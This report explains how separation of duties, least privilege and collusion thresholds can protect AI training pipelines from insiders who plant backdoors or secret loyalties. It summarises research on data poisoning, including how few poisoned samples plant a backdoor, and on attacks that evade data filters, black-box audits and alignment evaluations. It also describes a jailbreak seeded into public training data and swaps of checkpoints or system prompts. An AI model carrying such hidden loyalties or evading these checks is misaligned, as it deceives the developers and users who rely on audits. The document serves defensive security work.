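# Separation of Duties in AI Model Training: Dividing Control of Data, Training Runs and Release

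## What separation of duties means when an AI model is trained

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process among several people so that none of them can complete it alone. Accountants use it to guard against fraud, for example by not letting the clerk who enters an invoice also approve it. A similar problem arises in AI training when one researcher chooses the examples for a model's last round of training, approves the dataset, starts the training run, reads the test results and approves the model for release. She could add examples that teach the model to secretly favour a person or government, and no one else would check her work.

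A small team may well have given all four of these powers to one person because that was quicker, and most people who hold them will never misuse them. The risk comes from the rare employee who is dishonest, bribed or blackmailed, or from an intruder using an honest employee's account. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rate deliberate tampering by insiders as moderately likely. They are concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, and about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly on training data and model weights and attract less attention. An insider here means anyone with authorised access to the developer's systems, which now includes AI agents as well as staff.

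### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training program runs the model on trillions of word fragments, mostly from public sources such as web pages and code repositories, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. Typically a data team collects and filters the text, and a group of engineers runs the computation. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

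Post-training comes next and uses far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, which are scored by human raters, an automatic test or another model, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. These stages shape how the model behaves and what goals it appears to have. Post-training researchers commonly pick the data, write the scoring rules and launch the runs themselves. A pretraining run costs so much that many people have reason to look at it, but a fine-tuning run can be cheap enough for one person to start on their own. That is why the researcher in the example works at this stage.

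Evaluation overlaps with both. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and testing and safety teams probe them for abilities, dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour. In deployment, the last step, infrastructure and product teams put a chosen checkpoint into use, often inside the company before customers see it. Companies divide this work differently, so this is only a common pattern, but similar groups seem to make the large decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior staff and safety and security committees still make go/no-go decisions, while AI agents increasingly generate and filter pretraining data and supply the reward signal in post-training.

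The two training stages also differ in who can tamper with their data. Anyone can post text on a public website that may end up in a pretraining dataset, but Banerjee and Aarne note that this person cannot control whether the text gets through the filters or has the intended effect. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually takes inside access, though user feedback, such as a thumbs-up on an answer, is a partial exception. An insider can also study the data filters before trying to get past them, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than pretraining data. If they are right, dividing duties helps most in post-training, where one person can most easily hold all of them.

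### Backdoors, secret loyalties and why they are hard to see

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might normally write sound programs but introduce subtle security flaws when it detects signs of one organisation's software.

A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. Writers disagree about how much the term covers. Banerjee and Aarne define a sophisticated secret loyalty as one where the model schemes for its principal on its own initiative, across many situations and without any trigger, and they judge that current models lack the ability. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, counts any model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's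 interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. By that definition the problem already exists, since researchers can train such loyalties into openly available models. The broader definition is more useful for designing controls, because a company that waited for scheming models before protecting its training data would act too late. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the tampering may be technically identical for both kinds of loyalty, and that the models differ in capability.

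Both kinds of tampering are harder to spot than a malicious change to ordinary software. A reviewer can find a harmful line in a program by comparing the old version with the new one, and then delete it. What a model learned from poisoned examples (examples planted to change its behaviour covertly) is spread across its weights, and a reviewer learns very little from inspecting individual weights. Comparison with a reference copy does not help much during training either, because the weights change constantly and there is no stable original. The volume of training data makes detection harder still, since a few hundred poisoned documents in a very large collection can be enough to plant a backdoor.

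That leaves testing the finished model, and the results so far are discouraging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built models of three sizes with secret loyalties, then audited them by studying their behaviour without looking at the weights. Auditors did better when they knew whom the models were loyal to, but detection stayed low overall. Examining the weights can catch backdoors that such tests miss, though it is expensive for the largest models and attackers can try to design around it.

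In the same experiment, monitoring the dataset worked much better and reliably identified the poisoned samples. But Banerjee and Aarne report that data review failed against Phantom Transfer, a different attack designed to hide its traces in the data. An AI judge could not filter out the poisoned samples even when told exactly how the attack worked and what the resulting backdoor looked like. Reviewing data therefore catches some tampering that nobody would find later in the model, but misses the best-disguised kind. It also matters a great deal who does the reviewing, because in the opening example the person best placed to notice the planted examples is the one who planted them.

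### Two keys, and the rule about certifying

The idea entered computer security in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credit one of these, separation of privilege, to Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

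Twelve years later, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney extended the idea from single locks to whole business processes. Their 1987 paper compared military data security, which was mainly about who may read a secret, with commercial data security, which is often more concerned with integrity, meaning that only the right people change records and only in the right ways. Their two main mechanisms were separation of duty and the well-formed transaction, which means that staff may alter data only through approved procedures. The paper prompted a workshop that October, whose sponsors included the IEEE Computer Society and the US National Bureau of Standards. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records the meeting.

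In the Clark and Wilson model, the computer keeps a list of which procedures each person may run and which data those procedures may touch when that person runs them. Whoever certifies a procedure may not execute it, because they could otherwise approve a procedure with a hidden flaw and then run it to exploit the flaw. If this rule were applied to training, the engineer who certifies the program that filters fine-tuning data would not be allowed to run it on the data for the next release.

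The rule fits AI training imperfectly, however. Certifying a payroll program provides much of the assurance needed, because a correct program given valid inputs produces correct payments. But a training program without errors can still teach the model whatever the dataset contains. A developer who borrows the rule therefore has to extend it from code to data, so that whoever certifies a dataset neither assembled it nor trains on it.

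### Static and dynamic separation

Separation of duties requires that no single individual be able to carry out all the actions in a given set (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992, *Role-Based Access Controls*). *An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty* (Colantonio, Di Pietro and Ocello, 2008) makes the strictness adjustable. A rule is a pair ⟨A, n⟩, where A is a set of conflicting activities and n is at least 2, and no user may perform more than n − 1 of the activities in A.

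If A contains the four things the researcher did (selecting data, approving it, starting the run and signing off the result), setting n = 4 only forbids one person from doing all four. She could still select the data, approve it and train on it. The only remaining barrier would be somebody else's sign-off, which relies on the kind of test that secret loyalties tend to evade. With n = 2, each activity needs a different person. A developer can truthfully claim to separate duties under either setting, so anyone judging the claim needs to know which activities are in the set and how many of them one person may hold.

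The rule can also be enforced either when permissions are assigned or when they are used. Under static separation, no one holds both permissions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example is a firm in which nobody who can initiate payments can also authorise them. An auditor can check this by reading the list of who has which role. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both permissions but may not use both on the same item, so an employee can authorise other people's payments but not her own. The computer then has to check each action as it happens against the person's identity and the item's history. Ferraiolo and Kuhn justified this flexibility on economic grounds, since a static rule can cost a business more than the fraud it would prevent. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, described a dynamic policy that real businesses used. They also described a widely used product for protecting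 financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but failed the Clark and Wilson rules.

For a training team, a static rule might bar anyone who can edit fine-tuning datasets from approving a release. A dynamic rule would let any experienced researcher approve datasets, except those she had worked on. Research groups will probably prefer the dynamic kind, since the people competent to judge a dataset are often the people who build them. But it is harder to get right than in accounting, where a payment is one item with a beginning and an end. A model descends from many datasets and earlier checkpoints, and a researcher who contributed to one of them two months ago has, in a sense, worked on the model now awaiting approval. Colantonio and colleagues use the concept of a set of data within which a conflict can arise. For a model, that set has to include every dataset and checkpoint it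 descends from, so the developer needs records good enough to trace them.

Colantonio and colleagues show that a static rule declaring two roles incompatible achieves nothing if a third role carries the same permissions as one of them. For example, a company might forbid anyone to be both "data curator" and "release approver" but then give its curators an administrator role that can also approve releases. Colantonio and colleagues instead define conflicts between activities and use those to identify which permissions clash. This also reveals single permissions that are enough for two conflicting activities, such as access to a training-cluster account that can both change data and overwrite test results.

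### Least privilege, two-party control and compartmentalization

Three other safeguards often appear alongside separation of duties, and a developer can have any of them without it.

Least privilege means that each person and program has only the access that the job requires. An engineer who maintains the fine-tuning dataset, for example, gets no permission to launch training runs. However, if the company has defined the researcher's job as taking a fine-tuned model from data to release, she needs all four of her powers and can have them without violating least privilege. Separation of duties restricts how the company may define jobs.

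Two-party control applies to a single action, which takes effect only after a second authorised person approves it, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such approval for changes to training datasets and for putting a model into production. Two researchers who each hold all four powers and routinely approve each other's changes comply with two-party control but have no separation of duties. Separate duties are also weak if nobody checks the work passed between stages. If three specialists each handle one stage without examining what they receive, an honest engineer will train the model on a dishonest curator's data.

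Compartmentalization restricts what people know rather than what they are permitted to do. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of splitting the data filters between teams, so that one team detects spam while another looks for hidden messages and no insider understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that this lowers productivity, may make the filters worse, and gives more power to the few who do see everything. Saltzer and Schroeder class the military "need-to-know" rule under least privilege, so compartmentalization and least privilege overlap.

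### What the division cannot do

Separation of duties increases the number of people needed to carry out an attack. The size of the increase depends on how permissions overlap, and separation only helps if the additional people would notice something wrong or refuse to go along with it. A colleague who approves every dataset within a minute of receiving it adds little protection.

Separation of duties also does not restrict people who hold no permissions. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, which in 2025 gave users a way around its safety restrictions. Dividing roles among DeepSeek's staff would not have stopped him unless someone had been assigned to look for such text and had found it.

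Separation of duties also does not show that a model is sound. Training can produce unwanted goals that no one intended, and four honest people can each handle the model without noticing them. Pistillo and colleagues point out that standard alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Having an independent person approve the release removes the conflict of interest, but a person who relies on those tests can still approve a misaligned model.

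## Listing the actions that can change a model's goals

Before dividing duties, a developer needs to list them. The researcher in the opening example held four powers, but a real training process has more, and some of them look too minor to guard. For example, an employee who can only edit the log of which datasets went into a run cannot change the model, but she can hide what a colleague did to it.

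The table lists twelve actions roughly in the order they happen. A model specification is a document that describes how the developer wants the model to behave. The reward is the score an answer gets in reinforcement learning. A run configuration holds the settings for a training run, including which datasets it uses, how much weight each one gets and which checkpoint it starts from. A system prompt is text the developer puts before every conversation with a deployed model. For each action, the last column gives the other action most likely to reveal its abuse.

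| Action | What a dishonest holder could achieve | Which other action would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and editing data | Plant examples that teach a hidden behaviour, or remove examples that would correct one | Approving the dataset, if the approver reads the data and checks where it came from |
| Writing the data filters | Leave a gap for particular material, or make the filter less accurate overall | Approving the dataset, if the approver runs known-bad samples through the filter |
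| Approving a dataset | Let through data that she knows or suspects to be poisoned | Evaluating the model, though hidden behaviour often escapes the tests |
| Writing the model specification or reward | Reward answers that favour one person or group | Evaluating the model, if the evaluators have their own statement of the intended behaviour |
| Setting the run configuration | Add an unapproved dataset, or give a small one a large influence | Administering logs, if someone compares the logged settings with the approved ones |
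| Launching and restarting runs | Restart a run with different data, or add a run that nobody expects | Administering logs, if the log covers every job on the training cluster |
| Replacing a checkpoint | Substitute a model that she trained separately | Approving release, if the approver checks that the weights match the ones the evaluators tested |
| Evaluating the model | Skip tests, soften them or report a clean result | Approving release, if the approver can get someone else to repeat the tests |
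| Approving release | Release a model despite bad results | Evaluating the model, if the evaluators can see what the company released |
| Changing the system prompt | Add biased instructions, or a backdoor's trigger, after testing is over | Evaluating the model, if the evaluators test it again with the prompt actually in use |
| Administering logs | Erase or alter the evidence of any other action | None reliably, unless someone else holds a copy that she cannot change |
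| Granting access | Give herself or an accomplice any other permission in the table | Administering logs, if someone reviews each new grant |

Nearly every entry in the last column is conditional. A log exposes nothing if nobody reads it, and an approver who reads only a summary of the test results cannot tell whether the tested model is the one going into production.

### Tampering that needs no poisoned data

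Most research on tampering concerns data, but several of the actions in the table change what users get without any poisoned data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, suggests that frontier companies probably cannot yet reliably stop someone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different system prompt. If so, a swap is probably the easiest route to a secretly loyal AI, because the auditors will have examined a different model. The note offers no evidence about any particular company.

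Banerjee and Aarne share the concern about swaps. They are less worried about someone altering the weights directly, because crude alterations make the model's error rate jump, which engineers can see by comparing it with earlier checkpoints. A properly trained replacement need not cause a jump. They favour using a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the weights that changes if any of the weights change. Developers can sign the checksum of each approved checkpoint and regularly compare it with that of the model in service. They also note that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. A one-line change to the prompt could then activate a backdoor that another person planted months earlier, and a reviewer who saw only the prompt might notice nothing odd.

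The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code and making unauthorised modifications. The account comes from a Chinese news source cited by Reuters, and few details are public. Still, it suggests that even a junior employee can hold enough of these permissions to do damage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

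### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

How closely a developer has to guard its data depends partly on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Researchers used to express this amount as a share of the training set, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so if that share were fixed, an attacker would need far more poisoned text as models grew, and tampering would get harder.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training data per weight, a common rule of thumb, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random, and trained three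 models for each combination. The simple backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger.

The backdoor attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Whether the attack worked depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training data hardly mattered.

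The study's backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and very different from secretly serving someone's interests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, and in a side experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Anthropic also argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty is getting their data into the training set, not producing enough of it. That is reasonable for outsiders, but an insider who selects training data does not have this difficulty.

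Later experiments fill some of these gaps. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and the backdoor survived clean post-training. With one kind of trigger, the 4-billion-weight model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. With another kind of trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

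By the paper's figures, a poisoning rate of 0.1% is about half a million short documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the backdoor fired on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run that they describe as noisy. So a few hundred documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but a backdoor that reliably triggers a harmful action seems to need many more, at least when all the poisoned documents are added during pretraining.

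It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two groups planted different behaviours and used different model sizes and post-training, any of which could explain the disagreement. For now, a developer should not count on post-training to remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data.

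### Why post-training is more exposed to insiders

In post-training, a small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, in which the researchers varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. As in pretraining, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned two models to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference.

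The threshold can be even lower. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment with 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Those 90 examples were less than 0.4% of the dataset. One person could write them in a day or two, and they would not stand out among her ordinary contributions.

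An outsider is much less likely to succeed. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that members of the public can add to other people's web pages ends up in a pretraining dataset. Of about 180,000 pages from a public web crawl, 3.4% had a place for such text. About 72% of the added text survived text extraction, and about 5.5% of what remained passed the quality filters. This gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible, and point out that 0.13% of the crawl is more text than all of Wikipedia contributes to a typical pretraining dataset.

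Precision may matter more than quantity for the kind of tampering this report focuses on. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that anyone could instil a sophisticated secret loyalty through public data, since this may require more exact control over the model's behaviour than an outsider has. Someone with access to post-training data can choose every example, see the result and try again. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that people with this access also face lighter vetting, but nobody seems to have measured this. These insiders may not be the developer's employees. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an adversary could infiltrate them, though the practical feasibility of this is less well studied. A contractor's annotator may therefore be able to tamper with a model in ways that most of the developer's own staff cannot.

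### What a filter would have to achieve

One might hope that good data filters would make the rest of this unnecessary. Banerjee and Aarne work through an example to show how accurate a filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, close to public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens in total. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens, are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches a fraction *r* of poisoned text and the attacker needs *N* tokens to get through, she has to submit

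*S* = *N* / (1 − *r*)

If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to submit 287 million tokens, a thousand times as many as without the filter but still only 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter catches 99%, she needs 29 million tokens, or 0.000029%.

Some of the calculation's assumptions favour the attacker and others favour the defender. The figure of 250 documents comes from models nearly 400 times smaller and from a backdoor that only produces gibberish. If harmful behaviour needs more documents, as the results from Hu and colleagues suggest, the attacker's task grows in proportion. Document length matters little. Using Souly and colleagues' average of 1,680 tokens instead of 1,150 raises the total for the 99.9% filter to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the data.

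Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never discards good text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of clean text would discard a trillion tokens here, and fewer than one in 3,000 of the rejected tokens would be poisoned. A company would be reluctant to lose that much data, and no team could read through it to find the poison.

The most important assumption for separation of duties is that every poisoned document has the same chance of getting caught. This is a fair approximation for an outsider who cannot see the filter. But someone who knows exactly what the filter rejects may be able to find material that passes every time, and someone who can add documents after the filter has run bypasses it altogether. If an outsider has a 0.13% chance of getting a document as far as the dataset, and the filter then removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, she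 has to try about 190 million web pages to place 250 documents, while an insider who adds them after filtering needs only 250. Better filters therefore do a lot to stop outsiders but almost nothing to stop the people who run the filters or handle the data afterwards.

### Four pairs that should not meet in one person

The table gives a test for whether two actions are incompatible. If one is the main chance of exposing abuse of the other, the same person must not be able to take both, because she would be checking herself. In the notation of Colantonio and colleagues, each such pair is a set of two conflicting activities with *n* = 2. The test yields more pairs than most developers could keep separate at once, but four matter at almost any company.

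Data selection and data approval come first because approval is the last point at which anyone can read what the model is about to learn. Reading a small sample is not enough. If 90 of 24,500 examples are poisoned, as in the refusal experiment, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has only about a 31% chance of seeing one. She would need to read about 800 to have a 95% chance, and she would still have to recognise the example as poisoned, which even a fully briefed AI judge failed to do with Phantom Transfer. Independent review still helps, because a curator who approves her own data runs no risk of being caught at this step. A dynamic rule is enough to separate these two actions.

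Filter design and data selection should also be kept separate, because a curator who writes the filter knows what it will let through, or can leave a gap on purpose and later call it a mistake. A dynamic rule does not work well here because the same filter usually runs on many datasets, which gives its author an advantage over every one of them. The developer should therefore keep the two permissions apart permanently. The drawback is that curators often know best what bad data looks like, but they can still report failures and propose changes as long as someone else decides what goes into the filter. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend planting samples known to be malicious and checking that the filter catches them, and the filter's author should not be the one who picks the samples.

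Separating training from evaluation is harder in practice, because researchers test their models all day to see whether their changes are working. Banning this would be unreasonable, so the rule needs to cover only the tests that decide whether a model is released. A researcher who ran these tests herself could train the model on the questions, submit the one checkpoint that passed, or leave out a bad result. The evaluators should therefore fetch the checkpoint from storage themselves instead of accepting a copy from the training team. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of security controls from the US research organisation, recommends checking test datasets and model code for tampering during evaluation, but that check is of little use if the person doing it has a reason to tamper. Independent evaluators also need the right tests. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned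 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so an evaluator who measured only ability would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned models.

Finally, nobody should control the logs of their own actions. This matters most for the dynamic rule on datasets, which depends on records of who worked on what. If a curator can change the records, she can make her own dataset look like a colleague's and then approve it. The developer therefore needs a permanent rule that keeps log administrators away from every other action in the table. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage where data can be written once and never altered, along with a log of every change made to a dataset. The Forethought note predicts a strong advantage for defenders in the best-defended scenario it considers, which includes a tamper-proof record of all training data, so that an attacker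 cannot slip in data that the company never recorded.

The same restriction has to apply to whoever grants access. An administrator who can give herself permission to edit data or logs, and later remove it, effectively has both permissions even if her role includes neither. A developer drawing up the list should count the permissions each person could obtain without anyone else's agreement, as well as the ones they already have.

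## Counting how many people would have to collude

Separating conflicting permissions stops one person from checking her own work, but it does not determine how many people would have to cooperate to release a tampered model. Two companies may both separate data selection from data approval, yet tampering might take three dishonest employees at the first and one at the second, depending on who holds the other permissions.

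### The collusion threshold

A tampering path is a set of permissions that together are enough to alter a model's goals and get the altered model into use. Poisoning the fine-tuning data might take five permissions: editing data, approving it, launching the training run, signing the evaluation results and releasing the model. Swapping in a different model might take only two, replacing a checkpoint and releasing the model.

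The threshold of a path *P* is the size of the smallest group *S* of people who together hold every permission in it:

*k*(*P*) = min { |*S*| : the people in *S* together hold all of *P* }

An attacker can choose the easiest path, so the developer's collusion threshold is the lowest value over all its paths:

*K* = min { *k*(*P*₁), *k*(*P*₂), …, *k*(*P*ₘ) }

If ten paths each need four people and an eleventh needs one, the threshold *K* is 1. A path that requires only one permission can be completed by one person, however few people hold that permission. So if an engineer can change a deployed model's system prompt without anyone's approval, and the prompt alone is enough to make the model favour someone, dividing up the data work does not raise *K*.

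The formula builds on access-control research. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri's *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* defines a static separation-of-duty policy as a list of *n* permissions and a number *k*, written ssod⟨{*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}, *k*⟩. A company complies if no *k* − 1 people together hold all *n* permissions. A path therefore has a threshold of at least *k* exactly when the company complies with the policy for that path.

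One of their examples shows how easy it is to misjudge the number. A firm divides purchasing into four steps: ordering, checking the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. It wants all four steps to take at least three people, and it wants nobody to be able to both order and pay. Alice's warehouse and finance roles let her check deliveries and authorise payments. Bob's accounting role lets him check invoices, and his quality role happens to let him order goods. The firm meets its second requirement but fails the first, because Alice and Bob can complete all four steps between them. A manager who checked only whether anyone could both order and pay would miss this.

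### A team of four

Suppose four people work on a model's fine-tuning, and D is a senior researcher.

| Person | Edits data | Approves data | Launches runs | Signs evaluations | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | | yes | | |
| B | | yes | | | |
| C | | | | yes | yes |
| D | yes | yes | yes | yes | |

The threshold is 2, even though the work normally passes through three people, from A to B to C. C and D together hold all five permissions, and nobody holds all five alone.

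If the company takes data approval away from D, the threshold rises to 3. Only B can then approve data and only C can release, and neither can edit data, so they need A or D as well. Taking away D's right to sign evaluations instead would leave the threshold at 2, because C can sign them too. A developer can work out on paper which removals raise the threshold before asking a senior researcher to give up a permission.

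Adding an administrator who can grant any permission to anyone, including himself, lowers the threshold to 1, whatever D holds. If a second person has to approve every grant, the threshold rises to 2 but no further, because those two people can give one of themselves all five permissions. The threshold can never be higher than the number of people it takes to change who holds the permissions. A developer who wants a threshold of 3 therefore needs three people to agree to any grant of these permissions. An engineer with full control of the training cluster also counts as an administrator.

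### Hard in general, manageable for a short list

Li and colleagues prove that checking a static separation-of-duty policy is coNP-complete. This means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses the set covering problem, which is to decide whether a limited number of sets from a collection of overlapping sets can together cover every item. Here the items are permissions, each employee's permissions form a set, and the limit is *k* − 1 employees.

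The difficulty grows mainly with *k*, and a developer usually cares about small values. To confirm that a path's threshold is at least 3 in a company of 2,000 people, a program has to check about 2 million pairs. Confirming a threshold of at least 4 requires checking about 1.3 billion groups of three, which an ordinary computer can still do.

The calculation is easier still when the list of actions is short. Employees with the same permissions are interchangeable, and twelve actions allow only 4,095 combinations of one or more. A program can find the smallest group for every combination in about 17 million steps, however many people the company employs. It can also ignore anyone if a colleague has all the same permissions. In the original team of four, D has all of A's and B's permissions, so the program only has to consider C and D.

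Companies often take a less direct approach and write rules about roles, such as "nobody may be both a curator and an approver". A computer can quickly check whether staff comply with such rules, but Li and colleagues prove that checking whether the rules guarantee a given threshold is again coNP-complete, even for the simplest kind of rule and a threshold of 2. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that a related safety check is also coNP-complete in a newer access-control model, and that realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed their algorithm close to its worst case. For a dozen actions, it is better to calculate the threshold from the permissions people actually hold. The developer can repeat the calculation before changing anyone's access and reject any change that lowers the threshold.

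Most of the work is translating permissions into actions. Colantonio and colleagues observe that a large company typically has hundreds of thousands of permissions and roles but only a few hundred activities. Someone has to work out, for example, that write access to a certain storage folder allows "replacing a checkpoint". Missing one such folder may make the calculated threshold too high, and more computation won't correct the error.

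The access-control standard that Li and colleagues discuss includes a rule, often called dynamic separation of duty, that stops a person from using two conflicting roles in the same login session. They point out that the person can log out, log back in with the other role and finish the task alone. A developer relying on this rule should therefore still count that person as holding both roles.

A person can also hold the two permissions one after the other. In another example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, loses the permission to order, gains the permission to authorise payments and then pays for his own order. Similarly, a researcher could edit a fine-tuning dataset in March, transfer to the review team in April and approve the dataset in May, without holding both permissions at once. Li and colleagues suggest cancelling unfinished tasks when someone loses a permission, or keeping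 a history of them. Few developers would want to discard a dataset each time an employee changes teams, so the history is more practical. The threshold for a model should then count every permission a person has held since work began on the oldest dataset or checkpoint the model descends from.

### How likely it is that enough people are dishonest

Besides the number of people who would have to collude, a developer wants to know how likely it is that the company employs that many dishonest people. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people can propose changes to training data, 20 others can approve them, and each of the 220 has a 0.1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others.

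The chance of at least one dishonest proposer is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If proposers could approve their own changes, this would be the chance that somebody at the company could poison the data alone. The chance of at least one dishonest approver is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If the two groups are separate, an attack needs a dishonest person in each, and the chance of that is about 0.36%, roughly 50 times lower than 18%.

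This estimate assumes the dishonest proposer can send her dataset to the dishonest approver. If the company picks the approver at random, a single submission has a 0.1% chance of reaching a dishonest one, which lowers the total risk to about 0.018%. Random assignment takes very little effort, and in this example it reduces the risk another twentyfold.

That benefit shrinks if she can keep trying. Suppose one of the 20 approvers is her accomplice. She has about an even chance of drawing him at least once in 14 submissions, and a 90% chance in 45. She could submit harmless data until his name comes up and then add the poisoned examples. To prevent this, the company has to lock the contents of a submission before it draws the approver, and it should keep the same approver when someone withdraws a dataset and resubmits it.

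### Recruitment, friendship and reporting lines

The figure of 0.36% also assumes that proposers and approvers are dishonest independently of each other, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. The chance of an attack is the chance that there is a dishonest proposer multiplied by the chance that such a proposer has a dishonest approver to work with. Under independence, the second factor is 2%. If one dishonest proposer in ten could win over an approver, the total would be about 1.8%, five times as high.

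Trying to recruit someone is risky, though. Suppose that each approver she asks agrees with probability *a*, reports her with probability *b*, and otherwise refuses but says nothing. Her chance of finding an accomplice before someone reports her is at most

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose an insider needs one of 20 approvers to collude, and asks them one at a time until someone agrees or reports her. If 2% of approvers would agree and 30% would report her, her chance of success is about 6%. If only 2% would report her, it rises to about 28%, because nearly everyone who refuses does so without reporting her, and she can ask the next approver. A company can therefore reduce collusion without changing anyone's permissions by making it safe and easy to report these requests.

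An employee looking for accomplices would start with friends, who are more likely than other colleagues to agree and less likely to report her. Two employees might also share a grievance or a political cause, or the same foreign intelligence service might have placed them both. A company can weaken these links by choosing approvers from outside the proposer's team, although they may know less about the data. Copies of one AI model could also share a hidden flaw, so a developer that uses them as reviewers should count them as one.

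Reporting lines also affect the count. Suppose that B reports to D. Even after the developer takes data approval away from D, she can tell B to approve her dataset, and he may do so without asking why. The developer can account for this by counting each manager as holding the permissions of the people who report to her, which lowers the team's threshold from 3 back to 2. If the developer did this all the way up the company, the chief executive would hold every permission and the threshold would always be 1. That is too pessimistic, since staff can refuse or report a suspicious order, but managers' influence over their staff is still a reason to have data approvers report to someone other than the research managers whose datasets they review.

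### What fraud cases show about collusion

Accountants have long dealt with employees who collude. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes a study of fraud cases every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers, all investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. One person acted alone in 51% of cases, two people colluded in 18%, and three or more did in 31%. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more.

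If dishonest employees were rare and appeared independently of each other, groups of three or more would be much rarer than pairs, but in the ACFE cases they were considerably more common. It seems that once two people are colluding, recruiting a third is often not much harder. If so, raising the threshold from two people to three adds less protection than multiplying each person's probability of dishonesty would suggest.

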